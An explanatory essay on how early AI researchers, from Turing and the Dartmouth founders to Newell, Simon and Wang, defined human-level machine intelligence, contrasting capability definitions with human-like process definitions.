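# Early definitions of human-level AI: general capability versus human-like cognition

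## What could "human-level" machine intelligence mean?

A machine with human-level intelligence would be as intelligent as a person. People have discussed the idea seriously since the 1940s, when engineers built the first electronic computers, and for many of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) it was the goal of the field. Some of them wanted a machine that could do whatever a person can do, by any means, while others wanted one that worked like a human mind. Some in the second group thought it would also need something like human motives and feelings.

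A *human-level* machine is as capable as a person, however it works, while a *human-like* machine works by processes, structure or motives similar to a person's, however well it performs. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call the two "logically independent", since a machine can have either property without the other, and attribute part of the current confusion about AI to writers who use the terms interchangeably. The same distinction separates capability definitions of machine intelligence, which consider only what a machine can do, from process definitions, which also require it to reach its results as people do.

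### Programs and heuristic search

A program is a list of exact instructions that a computer carries out step by step. The instructions can work on numbers or on symbols that stand for words, chess pieces or statements in logic, which is why it seemed natural to ask whether a program could reason. In most early AI programs, people wrote the rules by hand. Most current AI systems instead learn from many examples. A training program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's output fits the examples, and nobody writes down the rules that result.

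Many early programs worked by search, trying the possible first steps, then the possible steps after those, until some sequence reached the goal. The number of possibilities grows quickly. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead (two for each side) means examining 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, lines of play, and looking six ahead means 729 million. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that narrows a search without guaranteeing a solution. For example, "look at captures and checks first" saves a lot of work but occasionally misses a quiet move that wins. An engineer may want a heuristic because it saves time. Since people plainly do not examine 810,000 lines, a psychologist may propose the same rule as a guess about how players think.

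### Four questions and two imaginary programs

Calling a machine "human-level" can be a claim about how well it performs, how many different tasks it can do, how it gets its results, or what motives it has, if any. These four things occur together in people, which may be why they are easy to confuse. Two imaginary programs show how a machine could be human-level in some of these respects but not others.

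A hypothetical machine called Clerk keeps accounts, translates contracts, reads X-rays, plans delivery routes and drafts letters, and it does each of these jobs better than most people would. Unlike any person, it compares each new case with hundreds of millions of stored ones and checks millions of possible routes before printing one.

A psychologist built the other system, which we can call Mirror, from long recordings of one student thinking aloud as she worked on river-crossing puzzles, which involve a small boat and passengers who must not be left alone together. Mirror can only work on these puzzles, but it models her reasoning faithfully. It takes the same wrong steps and loses track of the same intermediate results, so it solves the puzzles she solved and fails where she failed.

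Clerk is human-level at those jobs, compared with most people, but it is not human-like at all. Mirror is human-like, and it is also human-level in a narrow sense, because it is exactly as good at river-crossing puzzles as one particular student. Hardly anyone, though, would say without qualification that it has human-level intelligence. The two aims can conflict, because if the psychologist corrects Mirror's mistakes, it performs better but is no longer an accurate model of the student.

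Neither program has any motives. Clerk does not care whether the accounts balance, and Mirror reproduces the student's steps without her boredom or her wish to impress the psychologist. Boredom could be added as a number that rises with each failed attempt until Mirror stops. Mirror would then be more human-like but would solve fewer puzzles. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad ability), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between what a system can do and its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. They leave propensities out of their measure of capability.

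Skill and breadth come apart as well. Everyone knows the brilliant specialist, but there could also be an assistant that does a very wide range of things and only the simple ones. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turned this into a pair of measurements. Sort tasks by difficulty *h*, and let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks at that difficulty which an agent gets right. Its capability is the area under the curve:

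Ψ = ∫₀^∞ ψ(*h*) d*h*

An agent's generality is high when its success rate stays near 1 up to some difficulty and then falls steeply. On a scale of ten difficulty levels, an agent that solves everything up to level five and nothing beyond has the same capability as one that solves half the tasks at every level, but the first is more general because it solves all the easier tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that, on 25 problems of predicting the next letter in a series, one person was more general but less capable than a program. Such comparisons depend on how one grades difficulty, and a task that is easy for people may be hard for a machine. Most authors in this history use "generality" more simply, to mean the range of different tasks or situations a system can handle.

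Researchers still disagree about whether process should count at all. Burnell and colleagues list ten human mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, but they score only what a system accomplishes, so that their measure favours no particular way of building machines. Clerk would lose no points for its strange methods. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that a test score does not separate the capacity to learn and reason from exposure to the material. A system may fail because it never met the subject, or pass because the answers were in its training data, and they think every test of present performance has this fault. Burnell and colleagues ask for private tests with unseen questions, which would address memorised answers but not the case of a system that fails only because it was never trained on the subject. Subasioglu and Subasioglu's main argument, which does not depend on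 tests, is that a definition that covers only performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build. That is true, but a definition can specify a goal without specifying how to reach it.

### Russell and Norvig's table

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first edition 1995), which became the field's standard textbook, classifies definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether they measure success against what people do or against rationality. Rationality is an ideal standard that roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows.

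| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Programs that model how people actually reason (Mirror) | Programs that draw correct conclusions by the laws of logic |
| Acting | Programs that behave as a person would, as in Turing's test | Programs that act for the best expected outcome (Clerk) |

Mirror belongs under thinking humanly, because the psychologist checks it by comparing its steps, and perhaps their timing, with the student's. Clerk comes closest to acting rationally, since its makers care only about results. Although Clerk is "human-level", it does not fit under acting humanly. The standard there is Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from person in typed conversation, and the judge would know Clerk was a machine when it translated forty pages in a second. The table uses "human" to mean something to copy, whereas "human-level" refers to a standard of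 performance, which a machine can meet or far exceed without resembling a person. Russell and Norvig themselves see little need for copying, and point out that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that fly so exactly like pigeons that they fool other pigeons.

The table doesn't show how many tasks a system can do, so a program that only played chess might share a cell with a machine that could do every job in the economy. It also leaves out human motives, although a rational agent does pursue goals. The table is most useful for avoiding a mistake that Russell and Norvig say was common in AI's early days, when an author would argue that a program performed well at a task and was therefore a good model of how people do it, or the reverse. Clerk is a counterexample to the first inference, and Mirror is a counterexample to the second if the student is bad at puzzles.

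### Which humans, and with what tools?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "as good as a person" has no fixed reference, because people differ in culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to compare them on. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. That seems too strong, because the comparison is definite enough once an author specifies the people and the tasks. The difficulty is that different authors choose different people and tasks.

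Definitions of "human-level" usually compare machines with the average adult, the expert or humanity as a whole, though there are several levels in between. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" scale starts from an unskilled human, puts "expert" at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and ends with a system that outperforms everyone. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) choose a "well-educated adult" and explicitly exclude the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults, which they associate with "economy-level" AI. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, considers humanity as a single agent. He argued that combining the AI programs of 2020 into one would produce a system that on average beat any individual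 across all kinds of problem, but perhaps not humanity as a whole.

The choice matters a great deal for Clerk. It reads X-rays better than most people, but most people cannot read X-rays, and a radiologist might beat it easily. In any skilled trade, being better than most people is a much weaker claim than being better than most people who do the work for a living.

On real tests too, whether a machine counts as human-level depends on which humans it is compared with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists in the relevant fields average about 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A machine that scores 60 is below human level if specialists set the mark, and presumably far above it if passers-by do. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often compare their systems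 with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or paid online workers. They would use the whole world's population instead, and grade a question by the formula *L* = −log_*B*(*p*), where *p* is the share of all living people who would answer it correctly. With *B* set at 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Because nobody has tested the world's population, they have a language model estimate *p* from the results of narrower groups on school and reasoning tests. The human standard therefore depends partly on estimates from the kind of machine it is supposed to measure.

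Whether a machine counts as human-level also depends on which tools it and the people it is compared with may use. Yampolskiy imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which cannot multiply 317 by 913, and explains that most people can't either. But most people who have been to school can do it with pencil and paper, and with a calculator it takes seconds (the answer is 289,421). Machines are harder to separate from their tools, since a modern AI system may include a search engine or a calculator. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, because makers often do not disclose its parts and the parts may not separate cleanly. They admit that crediting a system with what its tools can do is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A test of memory for historical events, for example, does not measure memory if the system can look the events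 up. They say that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

### What psychologists mean by general intelligence

The word "general" adds a further complication, because psychologists used "general intelligence" as a technical term long before there were computers. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Marks in classics and French correlated at 0.83, where 1 means that two scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. Even mathematics and the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated at 0.45. Spearman attributed the pattern to a common factor, which he called *g*. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, or spread, in people's scores on modern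 test batteries.

Psychologists agree that scores on different mental tests correlate, but they disagree about why. Spearman came to think of *g* as a kind of mental energy. His critic Godfrey Thomson supposed that the mind has many small independent units and that each test draws on a large sample of them. Any two tests would then share some units, so their scores would correlate even if there were no general ability. The most common view, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, is still that *g* causes performance on the tests. The rival view is that *g* is a consequence of performance because it summarizes the scores, much as a price index summarizes prices.

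Either way, *g* concerns correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. It also describes a group, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that it does not measure how general any one agent is. A thousand exact copies of Clerk would have no *g*, because their scores would not differ, yet each copy would do all of Clerk's jobs. Krakauer ran the psychologists' analysis on AI models, treating each model as a test-taker, and found that one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, well above the human figure. This does not show that any of those models could do most of what a person can. Krakauer points out that newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, which by itself raises the correlations. The sample of 19 models is also small.

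Some AI researchers do borrow from this tradition. Hendrycks and colleagues build their definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy with *g* at the top. They mainly use its list of broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. They give ten abilities equal weight and ask how well a machine does on each, to measure the breadth and level of its skills, whereas Spearman wanted to explain why some pupils did better than others.

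The main names for the goal appeared in this order:

- 1955: *artificial intelligence*, in the proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College the following year.
- 1980: *strong AI*, the philosopher John Searle's term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind; later writers used it for AI with broad ability at or above the human level.
- 1996: *human-level AI*, in the title of a talk by John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers.
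- 1997: *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, in a paper by Mark Gubrud; Shane Legg coined the term again, independently, in 2001.

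## What did Turing and the Dartmouth founders set out to build?

The British mathematician Alan Turing was working on intelligent machines before the field had a name. In 1947, while designing a computer, the ACE, at the National Physical Laboratory near London, he asked for a year's leave to think about machines that learn. The laboratory's director, Charles Darwin (a grandson of the naturalist), told a colleague that the computer so far matched the lower parts of the brain, and that Turing wanted to see how much of the higher parts' work a machine could do. Darwin called Turing's 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, a schoolboy's essay. Turing never published it. Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, considers it the first manifesto of AI.

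### A brain without a body

In the report Turing considered the most literal way to make a thinking machine, replacing a whole man part by part, with television cameras for eyes, wheels, motors for the limbs and an electronic brain. He thought this was probably the "sure" method but much too slow. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, endangering ordinary citizens, and it would still have no experience of food, sex or sport. He believed engineers could copy nerves fairly accurately, but he saw little point in it and compared it to building cars that walk on legs.

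Turing proposed instead to work on a brain with little or no body, and he listed five things for it to do: play games, learn languages, translate them, break codes and do mathematics. He preferred games and codes because they need little contact with the outside world. His plan left out most of what a person is, and he did not require the rest to work as it does in humans.

The report ends with a chess experiment. Turing thought that whether we call something intelligent depends partly on us, because we stop being impressed once we have worked out the rules behind its behaviour. He had written a set of rules for playing a "not very bad" game of chess, which a person could carry out with pencil and paper. A poor player in one room played against an opponent in another, who was either a second poor player or somebody following the rules. Turing had tried a rougher version of this and reported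 that the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which he was facing. The machine in this experiment was human-level at one game, compared with poor players.

### The imitation game

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) moved the experiment from chess to conversation. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion. Answering it from the ordinary meaning of "think" would require something like an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

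The game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C). C sits in a separate room, knows the others only as X and Y, and has to work out which of them is the man. A tries to mislead C by pretending to be a woman, and B tries to help C. They all type so that their voices give nothing away. Turing then asked whether C would go wrong as often if a machine took A's part. The man's success rate at deceiving C is therefore the standard for the machine. Later in the paper Turing gave B's part to a man, and in a 1952 radio discussion he said that the machine must pretend to be a man. Copeland therefore thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman in particular.

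Typing also keeps the players' looks and physical abilities out of the game. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. C may ask about anything else. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, C asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying it could never write poetry. C then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the player answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but elsewhere in the paper he wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

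In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves asks why Turing switched to conversation after using chess as his example for several years. Turing gave at least part of the answer in his 1950 paper, where he remarked that questions and answers can bring in almost any field of human endeavour. The chess rules he wrote in 1948 might have fooled a weak player but were useless for anything else. A machine that answers questions on poetry, arithmetic and chess endings needs a wider range of abilities, so the new test measured generality as well as skill, at least over what people can do by typing.

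Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. That was roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the computer then working at Manchester, which held about 165,000 digits. People often reverse the forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, reports it as a 70 percent chance of fooling the interrogator, when Turing predicted at least 30. The target was fairly modest. Interrogators who could not tell the machine from the man would be right half the time by guessing, so a machine could meet the forecast and still be easier to recognise than a person.

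Turing set a harder standard in the BBC discussion of January 1952, with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, a jury questions one contestant at a time, and the machine must fool a considerable proportion of the jurors. Some of the contestants are people, so that the jurors cannot simply answer "machine" every time. Newman supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred", and Turing replied that it would be at least 100 years. This can be consistent with his earlier forecast, which allowed only five minutes of questioning and did not require the machine to do as well as a person. The remark was probably not careless, because the four men read from a prepared script and Turing had revised his part more than any of the others, as Diane Proudfoot explains in IEEE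 Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

### What passing and failing would show

Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. A man who tried to pass as a computer would do very badly, because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Turing called the objection "a very strong one", but he answered that we need not be troubled by it if a machine can nevertheless play the game satisfactorily.

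The answer makes passing the test sufficient to show that a machine thinks, but not necessary. The imaginary machine Clerk would fail on speed alone. As Copeland argues, Turing therefore cannot have meant the game as a definition of thinking, because a definition would have to cover machines that think but fail. Copeland compares passing to breathing unaided, which shows that a patient is alive, though a patient who cannot do it may be alive too. In 1952 Turing said that he did not want to give a definition of thinking, and suggested calling the machines that passed "Grade A" instead of insisting that they thought.

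The game is still close to a capability definition in that the judge has no access to the machine's methods. Newman noticed this during the broadcast. He described a dull way of finding a train, by testing every entry in the timetable, and said that if he understood the test properly, nobody was allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method. But unlike a pure capability definition, the game also requires the machine's answers to resemble a person's, including the pauses and wrong sums. Turing used this test of human-like conversation as evidence of something broader. Near the end of the 1950 paper he wrote that machines might eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". That is a very general capability goal, although he did not say which men he had in mind.

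### The child machine

Turing thought the main difficulty was writing the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working steadily at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work was discarded (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion digits). He wrote that a faster method seemed desirable.

Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the program for it might be short. He expected that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. Nobody would get the starting program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build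 one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the program's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to correct it.

Turing proposed to teach the machine partly by reward and punishment. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. Turing pointed out that this does not assume the machine has feelings.

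Turing had tried out a machine of this kind on paper for the 1948 report. Its behaviour depended on a table that was blank in many places. Whenever the machine reached a blank, it chose one of two options at random and entered the choice tentatively. A "pain" signal erased all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing trained such a machine, with an external memory added, until it became a universal machine, which can carry out any program given to it. But he found his method a little disappointing because it was too unlike the way people teach children. He first ran the machine under continuous pain for thousands of steps to reconstruct its hidden table from its behaviour. Then he worked out which entries he wanted, and rewarded or punished the machine until it had them.

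Rewards and punishments also convey information very slowly. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give the machine orders in some language. Once the machine had learned to obey them, it would need far fewer rewards and punishments.

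Turing modeled the child machine on human upbringing because he thought this would save work. The machine would start simple and go through a long education, but it did not have to contain what a child's mind contains. Turing was willing to build in a complete system of logic from the start, which no baby has, and he did not think the machine needed legs or perhaps even eyes, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had learned by other means. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the pupil. This fits poorly with a process definition, because a teacher who does not know how the machine gets its answers cannot say whether it gets them the way people do.

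In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said he believed that trying to make a thinking machine would help us greatly in finding out how we think. But he also said that attempts to give machines distinctively human but non-intellectual features, such as the shape of the body, would have the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers.

### The Dartmouth conjecture

In the United States, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer project. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky was at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester designed computers at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), they planned for about ten people to spend two months finding out how to make machines use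 language, form abstractions and concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

The Dartmouth founders based their project on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so exactly "that a machine can be made to simulate it". Brooks points out that they introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in the next paragraph without fanfare and without saying what human intelligence is. The conjecture is ambiguous because "simulate" can mean reproducing either the result or the process. For example, a machine could simulate the result of a person memorizing a shopping list by giving back the items on request. To simulate the process, it would also have to forget some of them, probably those in the middle of the list, for the same reasons a person would.

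In the first sense, the conjecture is weaker than it looks, because an exact description can satisfy the words "in principle" and still be of no practical use. For example, Newman said in the 1952 broadcast that he could write a chess program in an hour or two that would analyse every possible variation and find the best move, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to run. In the second sense, the conjecture is a bold claim about psychology, because it implies that people's own ways of learning and reasoning follow rules that somebody could write down completely.

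McCarthy and his co-authors used the word "simulate" both ways. When they wrote that a computer can simulate any machine that does a job, they were thinking of the job. They thought that the computers of 1955 might be too small and slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. Like Turing, though, they thought the greater obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the computers they had. On language, they speculated about process, suggesting that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture. But their working statement of the problem was to make a machine behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were ...". Like Turing's game, this criterion concerns only behaviour, but it does not require the machine to pass for a person, so Clerk would satisfy it easily.

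The Dartmouth proposal does not precisely define human-level AI. It does not say how well a machine had to perform, or compared with whom. Its conjecture covers "every" feature of intelligence, but the founders hoped only for a significant advance on one or more of their problems that summer, and they did not ask for a single machine that could do everything.

### Four research plans

Each of the four also described what he would work on himself. Rochester wanted machines to show originality, but he saw that a program which occasionally carried out a random instruction would only produce chaos. He stated the choice between the two approaches most clearly. Researchers could find out how the brain manages to be original and copy it, or they could take a class of problems that call for originality and look for any program that solves them. He thought either would probably succeed eventually,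 but did not know which would be quicker. He had put most of his own effort into the first. It struck him that a faulty computer produces complete nonsense, while people who are half asleep or slightly drunk say things that almost make sense, and he suspected that the brain's small errors might supply a useful kind of randomness.

Minsky began with a machine that learns by trial and error, much like Turing's, and argued that it would progress painfully slowly unless it could form abstractions. He wanted it to relate what it sensed to the changes its own movements would cause, and so gradually build an internal model of its surroundings. It could then try solutions in the model before acting, which would make its actions look rather clever to an observer. Minsky defended the design on the grounds that it would work, although people may well do something similar.

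McCarthy planned to study language. He too thought that applying trial and error directly to sensations and movements would not achieve much, and he observed that people seem to use language to handle anything complicated. English lets a speaker make conjectures and comment on his own progress with a problem, which the formal languages of the time did not. He hoped to construct an artificial language with these advantages and use it to program a machine to learn to play games well and do other tasks. Although he took the idea from how people use language, he would judge it by how well the machine performed.

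Shannon proposed two topics. The first was applying information theory to computers and brain models, including the problem of computing reliably with unreliable parts. The second was designing a series of simple brain models, each matched to an environment it could adapt to, and making both the models and the environments more complex in stages. He noted that other people started with chess or theorems, but he wanted to start with something easy because even the human brain adapts first to the simpler parts of its surroundings. Of the four plans, Shannon's was the closest to Turing's child machine.

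All four men took ideas from the mind or the brain, Rochester most directly and McCarthy perhaps least. They treated the human mind mainly as a source of designs. None of them proposed to compare a program's steps with those of a person solving the same problem, which is the evidence a process definition would require.

### The name

The new name, "artificial intelligence", is in the title of the Dartmouth proposal, dated August 31, 1955, but the documents of the time don't record why McCarthy chose it. In 1956 Shannon and McCarthy published *Automata Studies*, a volume of papers by various authors. An automaton is an abstract machine that moves from state to state by fixed rules. In their preface they treated Turing's test as a definition of thinking and objected that a machine could in principle pass it by looking up ready-made answers. Evidently they cared about more than outward behaviour,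 at least in defining "thinking".

McCarthy later recalled why he had wanted a name for the summer project that nobody could misunderstand. Many of the papers submitted to *Automata Studies* had disappointed him, he said, because they dealt with the mathematics of automata and had little to do with intelligence. He also wanted to keep away from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its founder, Norbert Wiener, had built it around feedback, in which a system corrects itself by comparing its results with a target, as a thermostat does. McCarthy thought this emphasis was misguided. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, he also wanted to avoid having to either accept the assertive Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

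These explanations are plausible, but McCarthy gave them long after the name was established. At the start of his memoir *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he warned that he had not interviewed anyone or looked at any documents, and that the subject needed a historian.

Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology came to the workshop with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. They preferred to call their work "complex information processing", and put the phrase in the title of their 1956 paper on the program. The documents show little sign of a quarrel over the name, though. In a statement of their plans for the summer, dated March 6, 1956, Newell and Simon used both terms and counted much of their own research as artificial intelligence. Brooks takes this as evidence that people adopted the new term quickly, without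 a formal definition.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon wrote that the word "artificial" bothered him because it suggests something sham, and that his group had favoured "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes". Both phrases suited researchers who wanted their programs to explain human thought, since people process information too. But he admitted that "simulate" was hardly better, because it can also mean pretending. He thought somebody at MIT had probably coined "artificial intelligence", but McCarthy had used it on a title page at Dartmouth in 1955.

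## Did a machine have to think the way people do?

Simon's preferred phrase, "simulation of cognitive processes", reflected a difference in aims among researchers. In the late 1950s he and Newell began writing programs as theories of human thinking, to be checked against human behaviour, a practice known as cognitive simulation. Other researchers wanted programs that solved problems, whether or not a person would ever solve them the same way. Both groups worked on the same puzzles with similar techniques, so it was not always obvious which aim a program served, as with the Logic Theorist.

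### One theorem, two programs

Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at RAND. The program searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. According to *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), the program relied heavily on heuristics similar to those seen in human problem solving, whereas most computing used systematic procedures.

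The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. Theorem 2.45, for example, says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. The program had in memory an earlier theorem that allows any statement "if A, then B" to be turned into "if not B, then not A". Substituting P for A and "P or Q" for B makes the second statement the theorem to be proved. The program then only had to prove the first statement, "if P, then P or Q", which was also in memory. The proof is short, but the program took about 12 minutes to find it because it had no advance guidance on which stored theorems to try.

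In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the same branch of logic at an IBM laboratory. It never had to choose. As Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, explains, it writes each problem as an arrow with statements on either side, meaning that if everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. It then finds the first logical connective ("not", "or" and so on) and removes it by a fixed rule, until only letters are left. For theorem 2.45 the lines are:

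1. not (P or Q) → not P
2. → not P, (P or Q)
3. P → (P or Q)
4. P → P, Q

A "not" disappears when its statement moves to the other side of the arrow, and an "or" on the right splits into two entries. In the last line, P is on both sides, so the line cannot be false and the theorem is proved. If the program reaches a line that contains only letters, and none of them is on both sides, it has found a counterexample. The program therefore always finishes with a definite answer in this part of logic.

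| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| First 52 theorems | 38 proved | All 52 proved, in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Gave up after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |

Wang took the Logic Theorist's figures from a report by its makers, who attributed most of its 14 failures to limits on time or memory. They also said they knew the program could not prove one of the theorems and believed it could not prove another. Wang's program also proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the book's first five chapters. That took about 37 minutes, but less than three of those were spent on proving and the rest on reading and printing. The two programs ran on different computers, so the ratio of their speeds is a rough guide at best. On the other hand, Wang's program proved each theorem from scratch, without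 using earlier ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* (1960) reports that he later had a machine prove 376 theorems in nine minutes, after he spent seven hours putting them into code.

Wang expected people to call the comparison unfair because the approaches were so different, but he thought it revealed "a fundamental inadequacy" in Newell, Shaw and Simon's approach. They had defended heuristics by describing an automatic procedure that would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang's procedure needed less than a quarter of a second of computing, and he replied that they had picked a particularly inefficient one for comparison. He doubted that machines would ever entirely imitate mathematicians in the more advanced areas. He found this encouraging, because a machine can keep track of large masses of detail that people cannot, and so might reach surprising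 results by unfamiliar routes.

Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled the AI community's defence that the aim had been to find out how people would solve such problems, not to analyse the problems as fully as possible. This is a fair answer, because a theory of how a person thinks should be slow where the person is slow. But the defence needs evidence that people prove theorems as the Logic Theorist did. The program's score of 38 out of 52 measures only its capability, and Wang's program did better on that measure.

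Wang's win also depended on the problem. This branch of logic has a procedure that is both complete and fast, while chess has no known equivalent. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), put the number of move choices in chess at about 10¹²⁰, far too many for any conceivable computer, and concluded that a program must use whatever information it has to guide the search. He complained that writers confused matters by treating "heuristic" as the opposite of "foolproof". For him, a heuristic was any method that improved problem-solving performance, whether or not people used it. Under this definition, whether heuristics are useful is a separate question from whether people think with them, though the dispute over the Logic Theorist had treated the two as one. Wang wanted to put off general arguments about heuristics until somebody had a realistic case with no efficient procedure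 to compare them with.

### Thinking aloud

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) held that a theory of thinking should be judged by its predictions. They wrote that a program meant to describe how somebody solves problems predicts exactly which problems that person will solve and how long each will take, apart from a constant that converts computer time into human time. Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), also predicted the steps the person would take along the way.

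The experimenters gave a student a logic problem and twelve rules for rewriting expressions, and asked him to think aloud while he worked. They recorded and transcribed what he said, then ran GPS on the same problem and had it print a trace of its goals and steps. Finally, they compared the trace with the transcript step by step.

GPS worked by means-ends analysis, which means comparing what one has with what one wants, picking out a difference, and looking for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. The programmers supplied a table showing which rules affected which differences. In the logic problems a dot stands for "and", ∨ for "or", ⊃ for "if … then" and − for "not". In one of them GPS had to turn R·(−P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R, which it could do as follows:

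1. R is on the left, but the goal has it on the right. A rule for swapping the two sides of an "and" reduces the difference and gives (−P ⊃ Q)·R.
2. The bracket contains ⊃, but the goal has ∨. Another rule turns A ⊃ B into −A ∨ B. Since "not not P" is just P, the result is (P ∨ Q)·R.
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule, which also works on "or", gives (Q ∨ P)·R, and nothing is left to change.

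Often the right rule did not fit the expression. GPS then set a new goal, to change the expression until the rule fit, and worked on that goal in the same way. Newell and Simon compared this to a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, so his goal is now to get one, and for that he must telephone a garage. George Ernst and Newell later studied whether this one method would work on many different kinds of problem.

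On a harder problem of the same type, GPS's trace followed one student's transcript closely but not perfectly. At one point the student used both forms of a rule at once (the rule lets one keep either half of an "and" statement and drop the other), whereas GPS took them one at a time. Later he decided he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression, and went back to correct it. Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in GPS corresponded to going back, and suggested giving it some hindsight about its own actions. They counted five such mismatches, "of varying degrees of seriousness", and called the program a "rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking.

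The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, thought Newell and Simon should have drawn the opposite conclusion. He wrote that Galileo would not have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. This standard is too strict, because many good theories start out with known exceptions, and Newell and Simon had listed theirs openly. Two of his other complaints are harder to answer. The researchers adjusted the program to fit a transcript and then counted the fit as evidence. When the trace contained steps that the student had not mentioned, they could suppose that he had taken them without noticing. A stronger test would have been to use the unchanged program to predict what the next student would say.

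Even so, the method supplied the step-by-step comparison that the Dartmouth plans lacked. GPS was a serious attempt at something like Mirror, the imaginary model of one student.

### How the field described its own division

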